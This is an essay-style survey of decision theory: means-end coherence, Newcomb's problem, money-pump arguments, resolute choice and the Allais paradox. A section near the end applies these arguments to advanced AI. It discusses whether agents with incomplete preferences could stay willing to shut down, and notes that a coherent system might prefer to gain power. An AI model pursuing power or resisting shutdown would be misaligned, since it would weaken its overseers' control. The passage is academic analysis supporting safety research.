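Means-end coherence does not settle most decisions. The traveller could get to the airport by taxi or by train, so neither is necessary and she is not required to take either. The requirement is also hard to apply under uncertainty. Suppose a man intends to arrive somewhere on time, and believes that he will do so only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he refuses to do. He also thinks there is a very small chance that he could make it by bicycle. It is unclear whether he may still intend to arrive on time or should only have it as a goal.

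Expected utility theory avoids the question by evaluating each option by how likely it is to get him there on time and how much that matters to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines outcomes as objects of non-instrumental preferences. Outcomes are therefore ends of a kind, but an agent cares about each to some degree.

The difference matters in Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate. An editor has asked him to review a book, and he ought to review it. Accepting is a necessary means to writing the review, but if he accepts, he will probably never write it. His colleague Professor Dispatch is in the same position, but is very likely to write hers. Suppose a finished review is worth 10, an accepted but unwritten one is worth −5, and declining is worth 0. If Dispatch has a 0.9 chance of finishing, accepting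 is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5 for her. If Procrastinate's chance is 0.1, accepting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5 for him, so he should decline.

Benjamin Kiesewetter disputes this verdict. If Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, he cannot do everything he ought to do. The calculation also treats his laziness as outside his control, when he could simply write the review. This seems right as a criticism of Procrastinate, but it does little to help the editor, or Procrastinate himself if he knows he won't change.

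Expected utility theory, however, has no place for intentions. Suppose going on the trip is worth 100 to the traveller, staying at home is worth 20, and setting an alarm takes almost no effort. If she cancels the trip because she can't be bothered to set the alarm, she is no longer means-end incoherent, but she has chosen the worse option. If she leaves the alarm off and still intends to catch the flight, she is means-end incoherent, but under the theory her only mistake is still choosing the worse option.

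Expected utility theory also requires much more of an agent than the everyday norm of taking the means to one's ends. To have a utility for every outcome, she must be able to rank catching this flight against keeping a friend or saving for old age. But she can take the means to each of her ends without having ranked them all.

### Serving ends or constraining them

Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, distinguishes two views of how expected utility theory portrays reason. The first, which she finds in David Gauthier, is that the theory implements the idea that reason's only role is instrumental. The second, which she thinks Savage suggests, is that the theory is a formal account of our reasoning and is not about means and ends.

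The instrumental reading is attractive because people have many ends, and "take the means to your ends" gives no guidance when those ends compete. Hampton's chapter *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998) treats expected utility theory as an attempt to fill this gap and argues that the attempt fails. People consistently violate the axioms, and some violations seem so reasonable that they count against the theory as a norm as well as a description. She blames the theory's structure, which she calls "too consequentialist".

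The cautious traveller from the opening section illustrates the complaint, since she minds the gamble itself and not only its outcomes. If avoiding such gambles is one of her ends, a purely instrumental theory should help her achieve it. But the independence axiom forbids some of the preferences this end would give her.

A defender can include her concern in the outcomes, as Broome did with Maurice's fear of seeming cowardly. But Broome had to judge which concerns are reasonable, and the instrumental reading was supposed to involve no judgment of anyone's ends. The formal reading avoids this problem, but its defenders must explain why anyone should be consistent in just this way, and they cannot simply answer that it makes sense to take the means to one's ends.

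Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, is more hopeful about a Humean interpretation. "Utility" has no single agreed meaning, he notes. Someone predicting the behaviour of corporations might use it to mean profit, but a theory of practical rationality needs a different meaning. He thinks that if Humeans are right about practical rationality, decision theory must play a very large part in their account. This makes sense because even if we can't criticise any single end as irrational, we can still criticise how a person's ends fit together and how her choices fit them, which is what the axioms are about.

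Dreier later used Carroll's tortoise to defend the Humean view. He argued that because we can't give reasons to someone who never draws conclusions about means from her ends, all ultimate reasons are instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this does not follow, since a capacity could be necessary for responding to reasons without determining which reasons there are.

Thoma thinks decision theorists have been unclear about what counts as an end. If a person's ends are her preferences among the options, it makes sense for her to choose what she prefers, but it is hard to see how incoherent preferences would frustrate her ends. If her ends are more basic desires, such as comfort or punctuality, choosing what she prefers may serve them badly, for instance when temptation has briefly changed her preferences. Thoma concludes that the central requirements of decision theory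 bind only people who want their choice dispositions to be stable across times and contexts. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues for a similarly permissive view of risk.

### A goal for each decision

Even people who want stable preferences may not be able to have them. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim describes a study of job offers that resembles the preference reversals discussed earlier. Students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days of holiday and one paying $36,500 with 5 days, and most preferred the higher salary. The researchers later asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday as good as the first job. Most students named more than $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with the longer holiday.

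Many psychologists conclude that people construct preferences when they need them. Kim argues that decision theory should therefore not demand coherence across every decision a person might face. To meet that demand, a person would have to consider complete descriptions of how the world might be, down to the location of every particle, which no human mind can grasp. Demanding coherence among preferences people cannot form would be like insisting that they consistently rank the sounds of dog whistles they cannot hear.

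Restricting the demand to what is relevant does not help much, because almost anything could be relevant to how one spends a weekend. Kim instead lets the agent adopt a goal for each decision, which determines which values count and how to trade them off. For example, a badly prepared runner might adopt the goal of finishing a marathon unless it would do her lasting damage. She should then rank finishing in temporary pain above dropping out healthy, and dropping out healthy above finishing with permanent damage. Her preferences need only be coherent and fit the goal.

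This seems too lenient, as Kim recognises. Suppose Steve must choose between two bets with the same average winnings, and someone will flog him if he takes the second. If his only goal is to make money, he may be indifferent between them. Kim answers that Steve is rational at the first level but not at the second, where he chooses which goal to adopt. A broader goal that included avoiding pain would be better by his own standards. The students with the job offers may be rational at both levels, and irrational only at a third, where they would choose a strategy for evaluating job offers in general.

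Much of the demand for wider coherence returns at these higher levels, although Kim doubts that rationality requires us to keep moving to higher ones. The argument from human limits is also weaker against people who treat global coherence as an ideal we approach but never reach. Kim replies that they still need to explain why being closer to it is better, and in what sense a person who gets closer is more rational.

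### Writing a book, one evening at a time

Sergio Tenenbaum objects to focusing on the preferences a person has at the moment of choice, as Kim still does. In *Rational Powers in Action II*, he argues that instrumental reasoning connects one extended action with another. For example, someone makes batter in order to make a cake, and both actions take time. Decision theory instead starts from momentary states of mind and requires the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

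A longer project makes the difference clearer. Suppose a woman has 300 free evenings and wants to write a book, which would take roughly 100 of them. An evening of television is worth 1 to her and the finished book is worth 500. Watching television tonight adds 1 and barely changes her chance of finishing, so she watches it, and the same is true tomorrow. After 300 evenings she has 300 and no book. If she had written on 100 evenings and watched television on the other 200, she would have had 500 + 200 = 700.

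It is hard to find an evening on which she went wrong. On a view like Tenenbaum's, she went wrong over the whole period, because she had the end of writing a book and never did enough to pursue it. She could have avoided this without maximising anything. If she had written on 130 evenings, her total would have been 670, which is less than the best possible, but nobody would say she had failed to take the means to her end.

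A decision theorist can reply that the writer should choose among whole plans, and that a plan to write on 100 evenings is clearly better than a plan to write on none. That is correct, but she has to follow the plan tonight, when television still looks better if she compares only tonight's options. The theory then needs a further norm about sticking to plans, because the rule for choosing among tonight's options does not supply one.

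### Causes and signs

All these views assume we know what a means is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways an action can help bring about an end. Flicking a switch causes the light to come on, playing a bar is part of playing a sonata, registering for a conference meets a condition for attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that would get in the way. In each case, the action also makes the end more likely. But an action can be a sign that an end will come about even when the action does nothing to bring it about.

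A puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and Robert Nozick published in 1969 separates the two. You can take a closed box alone, or both it and an open box containing $1,000. Yesterday, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted you would take both.

| | $1,000,000 in the closed box | Closed box empty |
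|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Assume that utility is proportional to money. Evidential decision theory uses Jeffrey's formula, which weights each result by its probability given the act:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

It therefore recommends taking one box. With these sums, one box has the higher value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

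Causal decision theory counts only what an act would bring about. In Newcomb's problem, the million is already in the box or not, and nothing you do now can change that. If q is your probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever q is.

The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so leave with $990,000 on average, while people who take both leave with $11,000. If instrumental rationality is about getting what you want, it seems odd to recommend a policy that predictably leaves people poorer. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has given the two groups different opportunities. Among people whose closed box is full, those who take both boxes do better, and the same is true among people whose closed box is empty.

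The best argument for taking both boxes involves a friend who can see inside the closed box. Whether she sees a million or nothing, she will want you to take both. You don't know what she sees, but you know what she would advise, so it seems perverse to do the opposite. An evidential theorist can reply that you should act on your own evidence and not hers, but that reply is weak when you already know what she would say.

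Causal theorists also point to more realistic cases. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking may seem to have the lower expected utility under Jeffrey's formula, since it would be a sign of having the gene. Yet avoiding cigarettes would not improve your health. Evidential theorists reply that your liking for cigarettes is already evidence about the gene, so choosing to smoke adds no evidence and you may smoke. This reply works well in the medical case but less well in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction may match your choice even after you have taken all your desires into account.

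The definition of means-end coherence contains the same ambiguity. Suppose the predictor never makes mistakes, and you intend to leave with at least a million dollars. You believe you will do so only if you now intend to take one box. By the definition, you are incoherent unless you have that intention, although it would not help to put the money in the box. A causal theorist could add that M must help to bring about E, or could say that you can only hope for the million, not intend to get it. An evidential theorist can leave the definition as it is.

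## Arguments that violating the axioms leads to sure loss

If expected utility theory requires more of people than taking the means to their ends, its defenders need another reason for them to obey the axioms. The most direct argument is that someone who violates an axiom will, in some situations, knowingly pay for what she could have kept for free. She would then fail by her own standards, whatever she wants. Dutch book arguments are similar, but the loss comes from a person's degrees of belief rather than her preferences.

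### The dean's three contracts

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a job offer in 1955. A university has offered a new recruit contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean could also offer her B, an associate professorship at $5,500, or C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. When the salaries are close she goes by rank, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But C pays $1,000 more than A, so she prefers C to A. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange:

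| She gives up | She gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | $20 |
| C | B | $40 |
| B | A | $60 |

She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean is about to offer her C again. She could avoid this by never paying for anything, but then it would be odd to say that she prefers one contract to another. Gustafsson assumes that if someone prefers X to Y, she also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y, so she must be willing to pay something for X, even if only a cent.

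The scheme works only if she considers each exchange in isolation. Suppose she knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers. She can then reason backwards from the last one (backward induction). If she were holding B at that point, she would pay to get A back. So if she accepts B, she will end up with A, having paid $60. She would rather keep C, having paid only $20. She therefore takes C, refuses B, and ends up with a contract she prefers to her original one.

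Gustafsson therefore redesigns the pump for people who reason in this way. The recruit holds A and knows that the dean will make these offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A and hear no more offers.
2. She can exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. She can exchange A for C, free of charge.

If she reached the last offer, she would take C, because she prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, so she would accept B, which she prefers. Refusing to pay the $20 would then leave her with B, and she prefers A even at a cost of $20. So she pays immediately for a contract she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. If small sums make no difference to her preferences, a longer series of offers can cost her more than a million dollars.

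In some earlier money pumps, the agent had to assume that she would choose rationally even after making an irrational choice, although someone who has just made a mistake has reason to doubt herself. Here, the series of choices ends when she pays, so the argument requires only that she is rational, and trusts herself to be, at every point she could reach without making a mistake.

She might say that paying the $20 was sensible, since otherwise she would have ended up with B. Gustafsson agrees, and blames her preferences rather than the payment. Because of them, she can't count on herself to refuse the later offers. His argument has three main assumptions:

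- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
- Decision-tree separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point, not on options she has already passed up.
- Preferential invulnerability: if certain preferences would force someone to be irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

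Because of the last assumption, it doesn't matter that few people will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to cost anyone money. Decision-tree separability is the most disputed of the three, and the arguments for completeness and independence both depend on it.

The recruit could also claim that paying $20 for A when it was available for free is a different and worse outcome than just paying $20 for A. Gustafsson rules this out with a principle like Broome's for telling outcomes apart, since he thinks it is irrational to mind being pumped for its own sake.

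Another objection is that an endless series of offers seems to trap even people with faultless preferences, so falling into a money pump need not show that someone's preferences are irrational. Suppose the dean offers the recruit a rise of $1, then another, and so on without end. Each rise looks worth accepting, but if she accepts them all, he takes back every rise and charges her $20. Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require her to accept every offer, because if it did, she could foresee this and would refuse the first one. He has only a tentative suggestion about what she should do instead.

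### Coffee with one, two or three lumps

A person without a cycle of strict preferences can still violate transitivity. Suppose someone cares only about how her coffee tastes. She can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but she can tell one from three and prefers three. The dean's scheme would not work on her, because she is indifferent in two of the three comparisons. But suppose that a cent is enough to break a tie, and that she would pay at least two cents for three lumps over one. She then prefers:

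- three lumps for two cents to one lump for free,
- one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, and
- two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents.

These preferences form a cycle, so the redesigned pump works on her. The weakness, as Gustafsson acknowledges, is that "a cent breaks any tie" is itself a special case of transitivity. He therefore gives another argument, which uses gambles. Here, the number of lumps depends on the colour of a card:

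| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gamble Q | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gamble R | 2 | 3 | 1 |

P is better than Q if the card is red, Q is better than R if it is blue, and R is better than P if it is green. Otherwise, the two gambles in each pair are equally good. If she always prefers a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better, her preferences again form a cycle. That principle is much harder to reject than the assumption about ties. Both arguments also assume completeness, so Gustafsson needs a separate money pump for that axiom.

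### A law job with a pay cut

Recall the person who cannot compare a career in law with one in music. Let A be the law job, A⁻ the same job with $20 less pay, and B the career in music. She prefers A to A⁻ but can't rank either of them against B. She holds A, and somebody offers to swap it for B, and then B for A⁻. Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she may make both and end up with A⁻ when she could have kept A.

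But she could equally well stop at B, and whoever made the offers would then have exchanged one career for the other without making a profit. Gustafsson therefore looks for a pump that forces her to lose. She again holds A, and accepting any offer ends the series:

| Offer | What she can have in place of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻: law with $20 less pay |
| 2 | A⁼: law with $40 less pay |
| 3 | B: music |
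| 4 | B⁻: music with $20 less pay |

The argument needs a principle of precaution, which says that she shouldn't turn down an option if she might then end up with something worse and could not end up with anything she prefers to it. If she reached the offer of B⁻, she might take it or keep A, since she can't rank them. Refusing B would risk B⁻ for no possible improvement, so she would accept B. So when she considers A⁼, the alternative is B, and she might choose either. Refusing A⁻ would then risk A⁼ for no possible improvement, so she accepts A⁻. She has taken a pay cut that she could have avoided by refusing all four offers.

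Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that she can protect herself with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. In the version with two exchanges, she has given up A, so she refuses A⁻ and keeps B. In the version with four offers, she won't take A⁼ after refusing A⁻, or B⁻ after refusing B. She will end up with A or B, and she doesn't rank A⁻ above either, so she can safely refuse A⁻. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, the policy never requires her to choose an option she likes less than another still available.

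Gustafsson considers a similar proposal, on which the agent sticks to a plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He objects that by the time she can choose B⁻, B is no longer available, and having turned it down is a sunk cost. She does not prefer A to B⁻, so it is hard to see why choosing B⁻ would be irrational. That seems right about the last offer, but she may still choose to follow the policy. If she knows that she will, she risks nothing by refusing A⁻, and it would be strange if rationality required her to give up $20 to guard against a choice she knows she won't make. Gustafsson recognises the puzzle and replies that his argument for precaution does not rely on any assumptions about what she expects to do.

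AI safety researchers have taken up the question because some of them hope that systems with incomplete preferences could be capable and still willing to shut down. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets out formal conditions under which such systems avoid foreseeable losses. It distinguishes being unexploitable, which means never being forced by one's preferences to accept a sure loss, from the stricter standard of never accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. A commenter on the paper objects that an agent following the proposed rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. This may be true within any one series of choices. But the agent might choose law over music in one series and music over a slightly better-paid law career in the next, which an agent with complete preferences would not do.

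*Why Not Subagents* makes the stronger claim that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise utility. A strategy is dominated if another one does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley answers that the argument considers only agents that refuse a trade whenever one of their several utility functions ranks the new option lower. This rule itself causes losses. Suppose an agent can exchange job A for job B, and then B for a better-paid version of A. If one of its utility functions ranks B below A, it will refuse B and miss the pay rise. An agent that looked ahead would accept B in order to get the better-paid version of A.

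### Frieda pays to bind herself

In the money pump against people who violate independence, a chance event occurs between one choice and the next. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* describes Frieda, who prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but prefers $1 million for certain to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Many people have preferences like these, which a later section discusses. Combining an 11% chance of each option in the second comparison with an 89% chance of nothing gives the options in the first, since an 11% chance of playing the 10-in-11 gamble is a 10% chance of $5 million. Independence therefore requires Frieda to rank both pairs the same way, but she reverses her ranking.

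Suppose she holds a place in a draw with 100 tickets, and it goes as follows:

1. The organisers announce whether the ticket drawn is between 1 and 89. If it is, she gets nothing.
2. If it is not, she chooses between $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100.
3. The organisers announce the ticket.

Before the draw, she plans to gamble, because that plan gives her a 10% chance of $5 million, while planning to take the $1 million gives her an 11% chance of it. But if she gets to choose, she will prefer the $1 million and abandon her plan. She had all these preferences from the start, so she will not have changed her mind.

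Now suppose that she can pay $100 before the draw to bind herself to the gamble:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble as planned, without paying | $0 | $5,000,000 | $0 |
| Pay to bind herself | −$100 | $4,999,900 | −$100 |
| Abandon the plan | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

She pays because she knows that otherwise she will abandon the plan. But whichever ticket comes up, she is $100 poorer than if she had just gone through with the gamble. Gustafsson's pump for independence works in essentially the same way. It directly supports only a weak version of independence, which forbids reversals like Frieda's. To get the stronger version that the representation theorem requires, he must also assume completeness, transitivity and a further principle about gambles.

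### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Frieda's result depends on how she handles a series of choices. A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will follow it. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices by backward induction and picks the best option given those predictions. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out.

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond used sophisticated choice to argue for expected utility theory. He held that someone who cares only about consequences should reach the same result whether she makes one choice at the start or a series of choices as events unfold, since the same consequences are available either way. With some technical assumptions, only expected utility maximisers can always meet this requirement while choosing in a sophisticated way. Frieda cannot, because she would get the gamble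 for free in a single choice at the start, but in the series she either pays for it or takes the $1 million.

Edward McClennen, who reconstructed this argument in 1990, used it to defend resolute choice. He identified three conditions on planning, which Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, explains:

- Dynamic consistency: if a plan is acceptable at the start, each later part of it is acceptable when the time comes.
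- Coincidence: an acceptable plan leads to the same outcome whether the person makes one choice or several.
- Separability over time: a later part of a plan is acceptable only if it would be acceptable as a brand-new plan made at that point.

The last of these is close to Gustafsson's decision-tree separability. It concerns the stages of a plan, while the separability behind independence concerns the possible outcomes of a gamble. Frieda has to violate one of the three conditions:

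| Way of choosing | Pays the $100? | If she gets to choose | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Takes the $1 million | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Has already bound herself | Coincidence |
| Resolute | No | Gambles as planned | Separability over time |

McClennen recommends giving up separability over time, because resolute choice gets Frieda the prospect she wanted without losing anything. Verbeek doubts that this success can show which way of choosing is rational. Following David Velleman, he argues that picking a way of choosing by its results is itself a practical choice, so the argument assumes a standard of rational choice when it was supposed to establish one. On Verbeek's view, any of the three ways of choosing can be acceptable in the right circumstances.

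Gustafsson thinks resolute choice loses its appeal once we ask how it works. If Frieda gambles although she would rather have the $1 million, she acts against a preference that already takes account of everything she cares about. If making the plan changes her preferences, she avoids the money pump by giving up the preferences under attack, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If the plan makes her unable to take the $1 million, she has an option that the original problem did not include. And if she just cares about sticking to plans, he thinks that sticking to a plan gives her no reason to act once the reasons for the plan have gone.

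The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that risks can still matter once they are over. On his view, someone who starts with Frieda's preferences may still take into account, after the first announcement, that she ran an 89% risk of getting nothing. She would then want to gamble when the time came and would not need to bind herself. Gustafsson has to say that this past risk is irrelevant. But anyone who thinks that what might have happened affects the value of a gamble is unlikely to accept that a possibility stops mattering once it has been ruled out. The argument for separability across possible outcomes therefore relies on a form of separability over time that many of the people it is meant to persuade will reject for the same reason.

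### What Frieda's ends are

Thoma raises a different objection in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*. To say that Frieda does badly by her own standards, we have to decide which of her attitudes set those standards. The objection is a dilemma about Frieda's attitudes to uncertain prospects, such as a 10% chance of $5 million, as opposed to outcomes, such as having $5 million.

Suppose first that her attitudes to prospects are among her ends. If her ends at any moment are her preferences among the prospects still open to her, sophisticated choice makes sense. But then taking the $1 million serves the ends she has when she takes it, and she can't be criticized for failing to serve the ends she had before. If her ends are instead her preferences among the prospects she faced at the start, she should stick to the gamble, and sophisticated choice is a mistake. Hammond's argument needs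 both sophisticated choice and coincidence, but neither account of her ends supports both.

Counting attitudes to prospects as ends also has the awkward consequence that instrumental rationality can't even forbid choosing an option that is worse whatever happens. Someone might want certainty so much that she prefers a sure prospect to one with a better outcome in every state. If that desire is beyond criticism, instrumental rationality can't fault her choice. To say that Frieda's $100 was wasted, we need to assume that only outcomes count.

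On that assumption, paying to bind herself is clearly a mistake, since she ends up with $100 less in every state. But then her preferences among prospects are only ways of pursuing outcomes, and there may be more than one sensible way. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who wants nothing but cookies and can either keep 40 or toss a coin for 100. Either choice seems a reasonable way to pursue cookies. Similarly, Frieda need not follow her preference for $1 million when the time comes. She can keep the $100 and then either gamble or take the $1 million. Both options avoid the loss without making her preferences separable.

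Teddy Seidenfeld defended Frieda by saying that gambling without paying was never available to her, because she knew she would not do it. Thoma replies that Frieda would refuse to gamble only because she chooses in a sophisticated way, and if only outcomes count, nothing requires her to choose that way.

The dean's contracts raise the same problem. If we follow Thoma in distinguishing preferences from more basic desires, the $60 looks like a waste only if we assume the recruit has a basic desire for money, and she could serve that desire by sometimes acting against her preferences. This dilemma is a persuasive objection to the claim that everyone must obey the axioms to avoid loss. It is harder to accept for anyone who thinks that a preference is a disposition to choose, because if Frieda regularly gambles when she could have $1 million, it is hard to see in what sense she is still disposed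 to take the money.

### From rational people to advanced AI

Some AI researchers have used these arguments to predict how machines will behave. In 2007 and 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that a system whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory will waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) extends this to agents that trade goods at inconsistent rates. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, one orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. According to Yudkowsky, a large family of "coherence theorems" shows that any agent that avoids such waste behaves as if it had consistent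 utilities and probabilities.

Thornley replies that none of the theorems people cite for this conclusion states it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to a numerical representation and are not about losses. Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem from statistics comes closest. It states that a policy for acting on observations avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of non-zero probabilities to every state. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments for the axioms are not theorems in this sense, because they depend on contestable assumptions such as decision-tree separability.

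Critics have answered that plain-English summaries always leave out some of a theorem's assumptions. One critic proved that if an agent has a fixed price for every exchange and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences contain no cycle. Thornley accepts the proof, but it rules out only cycles, and an agent with a price for every exchange already has complete preferences. The two sides largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about how misleading it is to leave out completeness.

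Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the prediction into three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems roughly as capable as humans across cognitive tasks:

- Exploitability: for each axiom, an agent that violates it would accept some series of trades that guarantees a loss.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI behaves as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

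Bales finds the exploitability claim unsupported because nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. The closest argument concerns someone who will pay a penny to remove a risk of disaster, however small, much like the person who gave survival absolute priority over money. She gets a slightly smaller risk in return, so her loss isn't guaranteed. Gustafsson thinks such payments are irrational too, though he admits that this is less obvious than in a true money pump. Bales doubts that AGI will necessarily avoid them but, unlike Thornley, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how a system behaves.

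The avoidance claim is a prediction about engineering, based on the idea that developers will work hard to make their systems competent and that an exploitable system is less competent. This is plausible for losses that a system would often face. But Gustafsson's arguments cover every possible series of trades, however unlikely, because he assumes that rationality cannot depend on luck. Training puts no comparable pressure on a system to handle offers that nobody will ever make. A system could also avoid losses in the trades it does encounter by following Thornley's policy or sticking to its plans.

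Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He suggests that a powerful system might still look coherent to us, because any remaining waste would be too subtle for us to notice. Even then, we might not be able to predict much, because the axioms allow almost any utilities. A system that satisfied them could prefer to gain power or to be switched off. Bales concludes that, at least sometimes, working out what goals, if any, an AGI is likely to have matters more than finding the right formal model of how it decides.

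## Risk: the Allais choices and rivals to expected utility

Many people share Frieda's preferences and see no reason to give them up. The best-known examples of such preferences come from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published them in 1953 as an objection to expected utility theory. Philosophers who side with Allais have since proposed rival theories in which an option's risk can matter in ways that expected utility theory does not allow.

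### A hundred tickets

Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You choose between L1 and L2 and then, for a separate draw, between L3 and L4. The prizes are in dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| L3 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| L4 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Many people choose L2 and L3. L2 guarantees a good prize, and an extra $100 seems a poor reason to risk getting nothing. In the second choice you will probably get nothing anyway, so you might as well try for the larger prize.

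No utility function fits both preferences. If you prefer L2 to L1, then

u(2,400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400),

and subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34u(2,400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2,500).

If you prefer L3 to L4, then

0.67u(0) + 0.33u(2,500) > 0.66u(0) + 0.34u(2,400),

and subtracting 0.66u(0) from both sides gives

0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400).

This contradicts the earlier result, whatever the utilities are. The two choices differ only in what the last 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. According to the sure-thing principle, they should therefore not affect which option you prefer.

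Savage chose as Allais expected when he first saw a version of the problem. After setting out the prizes by ticket number, he decided that his second choice had been a mistake and reversed it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to these preferences. One can judge them irrational, as Savage did, redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences fit expected utility theory, or reject the theory.

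### How often people choose this way

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky put these two choices to 72 people, with imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds. They reported that 82% chose L2, 83% chose L3, and 61% chose both. These figures cannot all be right, because the first two imply that at least 65% chose both. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, suggest a rounding or reporting error.

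A reanalysis of 81 experiments from 29 studies found Allais's pattern to be fragile. When John Conlisk offered 236 people imaginary prizes in the millions, 44% showed the pattern and 7% showed the opposite one, gambling in the first choice and playing safe in the second. In his pilot experiment with small real prizes, the figures were 4% and 6%. Allais's pattern is most common when the prizes are large and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see a plain list of probabilities rather than a lottery in several stages.

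The 1979 version favours Allais's pattern in another way. L1 differs from L2 by moving 34 tickets away from the middle prize, 33 of them to the top prize and only one to nothing. When experimenters split the tickets evenly, the opposite pattern often becomes more common. In one experiment that Blavatskyy and colleagues include, 56% of people showed it and only 3% showed Allais's. These results count against the idea that people have a single, stable liking for certainty, but they do not vindicate expected utility theory, because the opposite pattern violates independence too.

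### Second thoughts

Ahmed remarks in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that even if people don't choose as Savage's theory says, this may not matter for a theory of how they should choose. Researchers have therefore also tested whether people reconsider their choices, as Savage did, once they see that those choices conflict with the theory.

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people Allais's choices and then asked them which of two prepared arguments was more logical, one for Allais's pattern or one for the sure-thing principle. According to Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017), about 40% chose Allais's pattern in each of two experiments, but 80% found the argument for it more logical in the first experiment and 50% in the second.

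Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They paid people to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices conflicted with those axioms. Many wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to do so. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the design made the axioms look too attractive because it presented the axioms alongside nonsensical rules.

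They ran a similar experiment without the nonsensical rules and let people revise all their answers, not just those in conflict. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed her choices to fit the axiom and ended up endorsing it, and as intentional if she kept her choices and rejected the axiom. Nearly 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. Of the participants they could classify, about half the total, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% intentionally violated at least one. They chose lotteries in which a wish to avoid regret gives people a reason to violate the axioms, so the figures show that people will stand by some violations but don't measure how common such violations are in everyday life.

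Mongin (2019) argues that this sort of evidence is closer to what Allais wanted. Allais was interested in how rational people choose, and some of his followers in the 1970s designed experiments to find out which subjects were rational and what reasons they gave. Mongin thinks a decision rule gains some authority if such subjects endorse it. But the experimenter needs a way to identify rational subjects without assuming an answer to the question about independence.

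### Refusing a small bet

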